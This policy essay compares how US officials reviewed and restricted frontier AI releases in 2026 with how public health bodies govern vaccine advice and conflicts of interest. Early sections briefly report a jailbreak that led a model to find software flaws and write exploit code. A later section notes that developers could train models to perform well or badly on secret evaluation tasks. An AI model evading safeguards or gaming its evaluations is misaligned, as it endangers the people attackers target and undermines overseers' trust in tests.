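On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model for selected users. The directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

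The government cited national security but gave no specifics in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, that consisted of asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. The South African news site TechCentral reports that researchers at Amazon found the method, and that in one case the model wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

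Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But the government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had overreacted. The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Either those tests missed something important or officials later changed their minds about how much risk to accept. A written decision would have shown which. It would also have recorded that the jailbreak report came from Amazon, which was Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. There is no sign that Amazon acted in bad faith, but a reviewer would want to know about those ties.

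The models came back in stages. In late June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that, in return, Anthropic offered to give federal authorities its future frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which is a narrower aim than protecting everyone a model affects.

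A developer has few ways to contest such an order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export control law, exempts decisions made under it from the usual requirements for public consultation and court review. A developer can still sue on constitutional grounds, but the lawsuit would probably take longer than 19 days.

Delays of this length are expensive. Hyperdimensional notes that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 19-day shutdown uses up about a tenth of it. Customers who had built products on Fable also lost access, without warning or any say in the decision.

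Anthropic wants government officials to be able to block the release of unsafe models through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The access list for GPT-5.6

While Fable was still unavailable, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

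OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But Altman told his staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, as Mowshowitz recounts in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*.

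An unnamed source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 was "Mythos-like". Nobody published a definition of the term. It could mean that GPT-5.6 could break into well-defended systems unaided, or only that it could reproduce some of the flaws Mythos had found, which is much easier.

OpenAI complied but objected that such a process kept the best tools from users, including defenders, and shouldn't become permanent. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Until then, companies not on the list had no published criteria to meet.

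### The confidential testing framework

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished on time. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that only participating companies would see the details. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most smaller and open-source developers were not in the meetings. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework.

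To get the text, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group acted because it believed the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

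The government has since released almost nothing. In mid-September it produced 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except the names of two officials involved in the discussions. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides then agreed on producing key documents, but the government still declined to hand them over. On 30 October it withheld all 30 remaining records it had found.

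The government did have to supply an index of those records, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes it. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September, naming partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. So the government was still approving partners more than two months after GPT-5.6 became generally available. It drew their names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. A hospital or small utility that wasn't already a developer's customer presumably had little chance of getting onto such a list.

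The government also withheld the remaining record, a draft executive order from May that it identified as the one covering the framework's legal authority. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

Developers are using the process anyway. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and found the review "productive". But neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place.

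### Reasons for secrecy and the case against it

Some secrecy is easy to defend, because tasks that test whether a model can break into a power company's network could help a criminal do it, and a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to perform well or badly on them. The government argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and it cites legal protections for cybersecurity information, companies' confidential information and the president's internal discussions. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson also said that officials need not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

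A Semafor columnist offers another defence. Nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so in his view the framework mainly gives the government early knowledge of what a model can do, including in offensive cyber operations, and it makes sense to keep this private. He may well be right, but his account weakens the claim that the review protects the public, because giving the government's own hackers an early look serves a different purpose from checking safety.

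Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling". Fortune (2026) quotes him complaining that secret, voluntary rules cannot regulate such an important technology. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some test details should stay classified, but argues there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. If the criteria are secret, people may suspect that political connections decided whether a company passed.

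De Mooy (2026) offers the most detailed alternative in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. She supports security reviews before release and notes that export controls have combined public thresholds with secret methods for decades. A company selling encryption software could look up the key length at which the rules applied, while the government kept its code-breaking abilities secret. Similarly, an AI developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it.

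The usual public threshold is the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations and several American proposals use 10²⁶, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would exceed only the European threshold. Anyone can check such a number, but further training that needs little computing can make a model much more dangerous without pushing it over the threshold. De Mooy would therefore use a public number only to decide which models to examine, and would judge their danger by testing what they can do.

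She also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government cited a specific legal power to keep restricting it and gave its reasons. If the government reviewed 50 models and ran out of time on ten, one of them dangerous, releasing by default would let out the dangerous model along with nine harmless ones, while waiting would hold back all ten. A deadline is therefore safe only if reviewers have enough staff to meet it and can pause it when a developer is slow to supply evidence.

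Staffing is a concern at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian group for testing AI. Hyperdimensional says senior officials fired its new director, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days. Its other staff were reportedly barred from working for much of the crisis that followed. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing its assessments soon after Trump signed the order.

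Under De Mooy's proposal, every review would end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to a different authority. The public would get yearly figures and prompt notice of any restriction. This would be a large improvement for developers, but it would do less for someone who thinks the government has approved a dangerous model, because only the developer could appeal.

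### What the government stands to gain

Moving a release decision from a company to the state removes some private interests. Executives at a developer usually own a lot of its shares, whereas federal law generally bars officials, though not the president, from working on matters in which they have a financial stake. But governments have interests of their own, and some are as strong as a developer's interest in revenue.

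Competition with China is the most obvious pressure on officials. The June order commits the administration to enhancing US "global AI dominance", and CBS News reports that the White House continues to promote advanced AI because of a prevailing belief that the country must stay ahead. This competition can push officials towards a quick release, for fear of falling behind, or towards a release restricted to Americans. Either choice gives less weight to people in other countries. On 21 September, more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States and China, which have most of the developers of these models, did not sign, according to The Standard's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*.

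The government also has intelligence and military interests. The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and its director determines which models the government should see early. When a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the public usually benefits from a quick repair, but a spy agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it. The order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, but the NSA helps run it and could benefit from a delay. This is not strictly a conflict of interest, because both tasks are public duties, but it may affect judgement in a similar way.

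The government can also be in dispute with its suppliers. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Months later, another part of the same administration shut off Anthropic's newest models. According to Politico, as cited by Bove, Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic also had more to lose than usual from a quarrel with the government because it was planning a share sale.

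OpenAI faced restrictions on GPT-5.6 even though it had no comparable dispute with the government, which suggests that the security concerns were genuine. But the government held advance discussions with OpenAI and made a request, whereas it sent Anthropic an order on a Friday evening. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell how much of this difference was due to the models, to Fable already being public, or to the companies' relationships with the government.

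The courts have disagreed about the government's motives in the Pentagon dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. A month earlier, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. These cases show that a company can get a hearing, so the Cato Institute's warning that developers cannot turn to the courts is a little too strong. Its objection to the lack of thresholds and published reasons is more convincing. Cato cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, who has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate".

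The remedies for executives' conflicts of interest also apply to officials. The people who test a model could work for a different agency from the people who want to use it, and anyone involved in a dispute with a developer could withdraw from decisions about its models. The government could make both changes without disclosing any of its tests.

### Hassabis's standards body and Amodei's agency

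After the Fable shutdown, developers began to ask for a more predictable process. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under government supervision. Amodei had argued in June for a federal agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. TechCentral describes Amodei's plan in less detail than Hassabis's, so the entries marked "probably" below assume his agency would work much as the FAA does.

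| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Frontier developers | Probably taxes, or fees set by law |
| Who runs it | A board with a majority of independent technical experts, plus members from industry, government and the open-source community | Probably an administrator whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms |
| Legal power | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release at first; later, passing would be a condition of sale in the US | Power in law to block unsafe models |
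| Place for affected people | No seat on the board | No special seat, but probably public comment on new rules and a right to challenge decisions in court |

The body Hassabis proposed would be quicker to set up because it could begin without a new law, and he wanted it running before the end of 2026. It would test for cyber, biological and deception risks, a broader range than the executive order covers. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all welcomed the plan.

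This support is a reason for some caution. Money from developers creates the same dependence that outside evaluators have, and an independent majority helps only if someone other than the developers chooses it. The technical experts would have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies’ problems" while letting governments appear to act. He also argues that comparable international bodies worked only because members faced real penalties for ignoring them.

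Amodei's agency has a better claim to decide for the public because it would answer to elected politicians, which Lazar considers part of what makes authority legitimate. But a statutory regulator can still depend on the industry it oversees. The FAA delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency without its own experts would be under the same pressure to delegate. A president who wanted a particular model released or withdrawn could also pressure the agency's head.

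Neither plan settles how to handle models developed outside the United States. Hassabis would apply his standards whatever a model's country of origin, but he doesn't explain how a US body could make Chinese developers submit to them. The government would also keep its power to impose export controls, so the body he proposes might not have prevented the Fable shutdown. TechCentral adds that African countries would still have no voice in deciding which models reach them. Adding a few board seats for likely victims of cyberattacks and for people outside the United States would be an easy way to improve the Hassabis plan. For now, American developers have only the voluntary White House Accord and whatever the confidential framework contains.

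### Duties in Europe, California and New York

The written law is clearer than the federal framework, but it mostly requires developers to have a procedure and disclose it, and seldom lets anyone else make the release decision.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the binding AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
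| Release decision | Go ahead only if the developer finds the risks acceptable | Publish how risk assessments affect the decision to release | Publish a safety framework similar to California's |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Publish how the developer uses them | Publish how the developer uses them |
| Public consultation | Optional | Not required | Not required |
| Internal governance | Assign responsibility for risks, with resources and some independence for risk staff | Publish governance practices; give staff an anonymous way to report dangers | Publish governance practices |

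The EU's Code of Practice, published in final form in July 2025, comes closest to a rule about release. A developer that signs it may not put a model on the market if the model fails the criteria for acceptable risk, but the developer sets those criteria and judges whether the model meets them. The developer must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search has found nobody suitable. It then sends a report on the model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, though the public may see only a summary.

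The Code mentions community consultations and interviews with lay people, but only as examples of how a developer might gather information about risks. It deals with private interests more directly than either state law because it encourages incentives for staff to avoid excessive risks, but it does not require an executive who owns shares to withdraw from a decision.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. All of them must still obey the AI Act if they offer a covered model in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine such models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The EU can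 therefore stop a release under published rules and with access to the courts, whereas the US government has so far used this power without a published standard or a normal appeal.

California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must explain how they review their risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how they use third parties to check those assessments. A developer that rarely asks outsiders for help can comply by describing that policy. When larger developers release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators took part.

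SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of models, the stage outsiders usually know least about. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from this use, normally every three months. The public does not get these summaries, but an official could see from them that a developer was already relying heavily on a model months before its launch.

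New York's law resembles California's and has the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 went much further, and would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have judged the release itself, rather than whether the developer had published and followed a framework. The governor and legislature agreed to remove that prohibition before the law took effect.

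## How public health bodies handle input and conflicts of interest

California's and New York's laws let a developer release a model on its own judgement, as long as it publishes how it reaches that judgement. But a vaccine maker needs a licence from the FDA before it can sell a new vaccine in the United States. Health bodies give some people more say than others in decisions about vaccines, and they let some people with private interests take part. They mostly try to separate the people who supply the evidence from the people who vote.

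### A flu vaccine without a recommendation

A new vaccine normally goes through eight steps, and Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, mFLUSIVA, is stuck halfway. According to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*, the FDA approved it on 5 August 2026 for adults aged 50 and over. It still needed a recommendation from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but a court had frozen the committee in March.

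| Step | Who acts | What the maker can do | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The maker | Design and pay for the trials | Volunteer for a trial |
| Licence | FDA staff, sometimes with outside advisers | Submit data and answer questions | Comment when the advisers meet |
| Declarations of interest | ACIP members | Nothing | Read past declarations |
| Exclusion or waiver | Members and government ethics officials | Nothing | Ask to see a waiver |
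| Public comment | ACIP | Present data and comment | Comment in writing or at the meeting |
| Vote | ACIP members without a conflict | Nothing | Watch |
| Decision and reasons | The CDC director | Lobby, or sue | Read the reasons, and sometimes sue |
| Safety monitoring | The FDA and CDC | Report harms, as the law requires | Report a suspected harm |

The maker's interest comes in at the first step, where it pays for trials of its own product because few others would. The last step is needed because trials can miss rare harms. If a vaccine seriously injures one infant in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that a trial vaccinating 10,000 infants will have no cases. ACIP recommended RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in 1998. Its maker withdrew it in 1999 after doctors reported a rare bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies.

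ACIP's role is formally advisory, but Congress requires most private health plans to cover the vaccines ACIP recommends at no charge to the patient. Without a recommendation, a 58-year-old who wants mFLUSIVA may have to pay for it, and pharmacists in some states may not be allowed to give it. A 70-year-old on Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, gets it free because Congress wrote flu vaccines into that programme directly.

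Other countries give their committees more power. In England, the health secretary must carry out certain recommendations of the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, as far as is reasonably practicable, if the government asked for the advice and the committee found the vaccine cost-effective. *Value and effectiveness of National Immunization Technical Advisory Groups* (Bell, Blanchard and colleagues, 2019) reports that Sri Lanka's committee can revise the national vaccination schedule itself.

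### What the law requires of the advisers

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) governs ACIP and more than 900 other US committees. A federal judge's ruling on ACIP, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), sets out the Act's main requirements. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee does. Neither a special interest nor the appointing official may inappropriately influence the committee's advice. Under the accompanying regulations, agencies should consider which groups the advice could affect, and a committee that needs technical expertise should include people who have it.

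FACA also opens meetings to the public and lets interested people submit statements, but balance doesn't mean that every viewpoint gets an equal share of the seats. Murphy reads the law as requiring a vaccine committee to balance the views of relevant experts, so it doesn't need one member who thinks measles is harmless for every member who thinks it is dangerous. This protects the quality of the advice, but it gives little power to a parent who believes a vaccine injured their child. ACIP's membership plan slightly offsets this by listing consumer issues and the perspective of local health departments among the specialties to consider.

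Section 208 of the US federal criminal code bars executive branch officials from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter if they know it affects their own finances or those of their spouse, minor children, business partners, employer or prospective employer. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation. Outside experts who vote on federal committees usually serve as special government employees, and American Action Forum's *Federal advisory committees health expertise at risk public trust in decline* notes that the financial-interest laws apply to them too.

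An official can waive the ban in writing if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's work or, for advisory committee members only, if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. The second ground means an expert can legally vote despite an interest that is likely to affect their work. The FDA has used waivers for people with "essential expertise", according to CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*.

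ACIP's rule is stricter in one respect. CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members* explains that the chair asks members to declare conflicts at the start of each meeting and again before each vote. A member who has a conflict over mFLUSIVA because Moderna funds their research, for example, must stay out of the discussion and the vote on that vaccine. They also can't vote on Moderna's other products or on other companies' vaccines that compete directly with mFLUSIVA. The ban on voting on competing vaccines makes sense because Lurie's study of FDA committees found that ties to competitors had the clearest association with votes.

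European law is worded more strictly still. Article 63 of the EU's 2004 regulation on the European Medicines Agency forbids committee members and experts to have any interest in the drug industry that could affect their impartiality, and requires them to declare their financial interests every year. But the agency has to decide which interests "could" have that effect, which takes much the same judgement as an American official uses when considering a waiver.

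The World Health Organization (WHO) has regulations that require members of its expert panels to serve WHO alone, take no instructions from governments and disclose anything that could create a conflict of interest. The declaration form covers the previous four years. WHO can then accept the expert, keep them out of part of the work or exclude them altogether.

| Rule | Status | What it demands | What can follow from a breach |
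|---|---|---|---|
| FACA | US law | Balance, openness and no improper influence | A lawsuit, if the person suing can show an injury |
| Section 208 | US criminal law | Staying out of matters that affect one's own finances, unless an official grants a waiver | Prison or a fine |
| Article 63 | EU law | No interest that could affect impartiality | Exclusion from the agency's work |
| WHO's expert regulations | A condition of serving | Disclosure and independence from governments | Loss of the role |
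| American Public Health Association's code | Professional ethics | Honesty, engagement and no undue influence from secondary interests | Criticism from colleagues |

### Professional ethics and fair reasons

Under the American Public Health Association's code of ethics, revised in 2019, public health workers should include and engage the communities their decisions affect, and check whether those people had a meaningful opportunity to take part. They should also keep secondary interests from unduly influencing their work. The code doesn't guarantee anyone an equal vote, and the association can't fine an official who ignores it.

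A code can still cover conduct that criminal law does not. Section 208 covers financial interests, so an official who supports a vaccine programme because it would advance their career has not necessarily broken it, but they have let a secondary interest influence the decision.

Neither the law nor the code explains how to choose between people whose needs conflict. In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on this problem for health insurers that had to refuse some treatments. Reasonable people disagree about whether to spend a limited budget on a few very sick patients or many mildly ill ones, and no agreed principle settles the matter. Daniels and Sabin therefore asked what sort of process the losing side could accept. Their answer, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

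- Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
- Appeal: people can challenge the decision, and new evidence can reopen it.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the decision-makers meet the first three conditions.

Suppose a committee declined to recommend mFLUSIVA over older vaccines for people over 65. Medicare pays about $171 a dose for it and about $123 for the older high-dose vaccines, a difference of $48. If the new vaccine prevented 400 more hospital stays per million people, each stay avoided would cost an extra $120,000. A patient might think that worth paying and still accept cost as a relevant reason for the decision, but could not reasonably be expected to accept the reason that a rival's factory employs people in the chair's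 home town.

The conditions are less demanding than they seem. A committee could meet the first two without hearing from any patients, and could write excellent reasons for a decision it had made on other grounds. Someone also has to decide who counts as fair-minded. Later writers on hospital budgets proposed a fifth condition, reducing differences in power among the participants.

ACIP has traditionally met and voted in public, but someone who disagrees with a recommendation can do little except return with new evidence or go to court. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on which treatments the health service should pay for, has a formal appeal panel. However, only organisations that took part in the appraisal, such as the treatment's manufacturer and patient groups, can appeal.

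### When companies may speak, and when they may not

Many health committees hear from companies but give them no vote. The FDA's vaccine advisers include an industry representative who can join the discussion but not vote, and usually a consumer representative who can do both.

*Acceptability and feasibility of a national essential medicines list in Canada* (Jarvis, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) found support for a similar arrangement in interviews with 21 people from government, industry and civil society. The interviewees disagreed about which medicines the list should include, but agreed that an independent body should choose them. One federal official wanted the body to have seats for patients, carers, clinicians and First Nations, and none for industry. A civil society participant thought citizens had to be involved, but found it "always very tricky" to choose people who weren't focused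 on one disease. Only two interviewees came from the private sector, and one of the researchers had campaigned for such a list.

Public health bodies give tobacco companies less access than a non-voting participant would have. Article 5.3 of WHO's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Buse, Mialon and Jones (2021), in *Thinking Politically About UN Political Declarations*, take this to mean that governments must exclude the industry from making policy, though the treaty's wording is a little vaguer. Under guidelines that member states adopted in 2008, governments should keep tobacco employees off health policy committees, and should meet the companies openly and only when regulation strictly requires it. WHO itself goes further and refuses to engage with the industry at all.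 The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

The usual justification for excluding tobacco companies is that no level of smoking is safe, so the industry's interests can't be reconciled with the public's. Buse and colleagues would extend this reasoning to other companies. They propose an index of how much each company harms health, run by an independent panel. Companies above a set score would be automatically excluded from United Nations consultations, but could regain their place by making less harmful products.

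Buse and colleagues rely partly on a study of 159 public statements about a 2018 UN declaration on diseases such as cancer and diabetes. Companies and rich countries opposed tighter restrictions on business, while campaign groups, academics and poorer countries wanted them. The final text left out taxes on sugary drinks, which WHO recommends. This fits the idea that companies weakened the declaration, but rich countries wanted much the same thing and have far more power at the UN. Buse and colleagues acknowledge that an excluded company could still lobby national delegations.

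Carriedo, Lauber and colleagues (2021), in *Lacking Clarity or Strategic Ambiguity?*, object to the word "stakeholder". Putting a soft drinks company and a diabetes charity in the same category in a consultation suggests that their interests can be aligned and makes the conflict harder to see. They don't think disclosure can fix this. They want checks on who funds the charities, an independent committee to decide who takes part, and a record of which proposals the organisers adopted or dropped and why.

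Food companies reply that individual disclosure already deals with conflicts, and that stricter rules would deprive health programmes of the companies' knowledge and money. The point about knowledge is clearly right for vaccines, since a committee that refused to hear from Moderna would know very little about Moderna's vaccine. Tobacco policy depends far less on tobacco companies' knowledge. The case for excluding companies is strongest where their product has no health benefit and others can supply the evidence, and a vaccine maker meets neither condition.

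### Patient representatives with conflicts of their own

Companies excluded from a panel can still influence it if they fund the people who remain. Kanter and Mankowitz found that companies funded groups in which the FDA's patient representatives were active, and *Conflict of interest issues when engaging stakeholders* (Khabsa, Petkovic and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that some representatives had received industry fees themselves. In another study, patients who spoke at public hearings on new drugs were more likely to support approval if they disclosed a conflict. As with expert votes, the money may not be the cause, since a patient who has done well on a company's drug may both praise it and let the company pay for travel to the hearing.

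Guideline writers have paid less attention to stakeholders' conflicts of interest than to those of experts. Khabsa and colleagues mention a ten-step guide to involving patients that suggests letting them assess the panel's conflicts but gives no specific advice on the patients' own. Their paper mostly identifies gaps, since they were planning a review of the subject. They also point out that policymakers may want to please the public or protect their professional standing, and that some stakeholders, such as private companies, may deserve only a partial role or none.

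A health body could use the same declaration form for everyone who takes part. That would be fair, but it might discourage volunteers, and some patient groups have no funding except from drug companies. Public funding for patients' travel and training would reduce this dependence more directly than a longer form would.

### National vaccine committees that lack basic rules

Many countries don't have a vaccine committee with even basic procedures. Bell and colleagues report how many countries had a vaccine committee in 2016, and how many of those committees met six criteria that WHO and UNICEF use. These include a legal or administrative basis, written terms of reference, at least one meeting a year and a requirement that members declare conflicts of interest.

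| Countries | Total | Had an official committee | Committee met all six criteria | Share of countries meeting all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 31 | 16 | 11 | 35% |
| Middle-income | 109 | 67 | 42 | 39% |
| Others, mostly high-income | 54 | 36 | 30 | 56% |
| All WHO member states | 194 | 119 | 83 | 43% |

This was a large improvement on 2010, when one low-income country met all six. But governments report these results themselves, and the criterion on conflicts covers only whether members must declare them. A committee could pass even if it did nothing about a member who declared shares in a vaccine company. In 134 interviews and 82 documents about poorer countries, Bell and colleagues found that common weaknesses included inadequate management of conflicts, unreliable funding and a lack of openness.

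A strict conflict-of-interest rule might exclude most of a small country's few specialists. One interviewee suggested that several such countries share an advisory committee. Another described a health ministry that introduced the HPV vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer, without involving its committee. The ministry met public resistance and ended up with low coverage in just two regions, after which it gave the committee a bigger role. The example suggests that skipping the experts can take more time than it saves, though it doesn't prove that the committee would have prevented these problems.

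### The dismissal of every US vaccine adviser

On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. He called the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). He had also said that 97% of its members had conflicts of interest.

*Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, traces the 97% figure to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. The Sun Malaysia's *Vaccine panel conflicts at historic low when Kennedy fired members* instead mentions a report from 2007. The figure also appears in a 2009 report by the health department's inspector general, who found that 97% of the advisers on CDC committees had left something out of their disclosure forms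 in 2007. That was a serious record-keeping failure, but an incomplete form does not by itself mean that an adviser had a conflict.

The research letter measured the conflicts members reported between 2000 and 2024. ACIP's annual rate fell from 42.8% to 5%. From 2016 onwards, an average of 6.2% of its members reported a conflict at any given meeting, according to Medical Economics' *USC study*, and most of these conflicts involved research funding rather than personal income. The figure for the FDA's vaccine committee was 1.9%. Peter Lurie, one of the researchers, had criticised the FDA in 2006 for tolerating conflicts. He said Kennedy was right that the issue mattered but wrong that conflicts were present at substantial levels.

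These figures depend on members declaring their interests honestly, and the inspector general's findings are a reason to be careful with the older ones. The FDA figure counts only members who needed a waiver, so it misses anyone the agency had already excluded. Still, 6.2% of a 17-member committee is about one person, whom ACIP's rule would already have kept out of the relevant vote. Financial conflicts on this scale could justify enforcing the rule better or removing a member who broke it, but they don't come close to justifying the removal of all 17 members.

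A better argument for Kennedy's side would be that people who spend their careers on vaccines may sincerely overrate them. That would support appointing a wider range of experts, but his replacements had their own bias. NPR's *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies* (2026) describes them as largely people who had also criticised vaccines. Kennedy named the first of them two days after the dismissals. He also removed representatives of medical organisations from ACIP's working groups, calling the organisations "special interest groups".

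The new committee voted to weaken the recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued. The American Public Health Association, which wrote the ethics code, says it is also a plaintiff.

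In *Defendants Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the government argued that the new committee was fairly balanced and that the CDC could change its recommendations without consulting ACIP. It cited the members' advanced degrees and varied clinical and research experience, and said its wider aim was to restore trust and increase the use of well-established vaccines. Critics objected to both the process and the results. Your Local Epidemiologist complained in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* that evidence was presented selectively at the committee's meetings and that CDC scientists weren't allowed to present their own data.

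Murphy sided mainly with the medical groups on 16 March 2026. He found that at most six of the 15 current members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Two of those six had only just joined, and he assumed without checking that they were qualified. Choosing members had historically taken about two years, with public calls for candidates and detailed vetting, but Kennedy's first appointments took four months at most. The government hadn't explained why it abandoned the usual procedure. Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members, all the new committee's votes and the January changes to the childhood vaccine schedule.

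The ruling is preliminary and didn't reinstate the dismissed members. Murphy didn't decide whether Kennedy had improperly influenced the committee, because the lack of balance was enough for his order. He suspended some members whose vaccine experience he accepted, reasoning that a faulty process had tainted the whole group.

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members. In *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), it pointed to the judge's member-by-member review of their qualifications. *ACIP Goes Back to Court* (Malone and Malone), co-written by Robert Malone, one of the 13, adds that the Biden administration replaced two scientific committees at the Environmental Protection Agency in 2021, and that a court rejected a claim that the new ones were unbalanced. The precedent supports a government's right to replace its advisers, but it doesn't show that these particular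 replacements were balanced.

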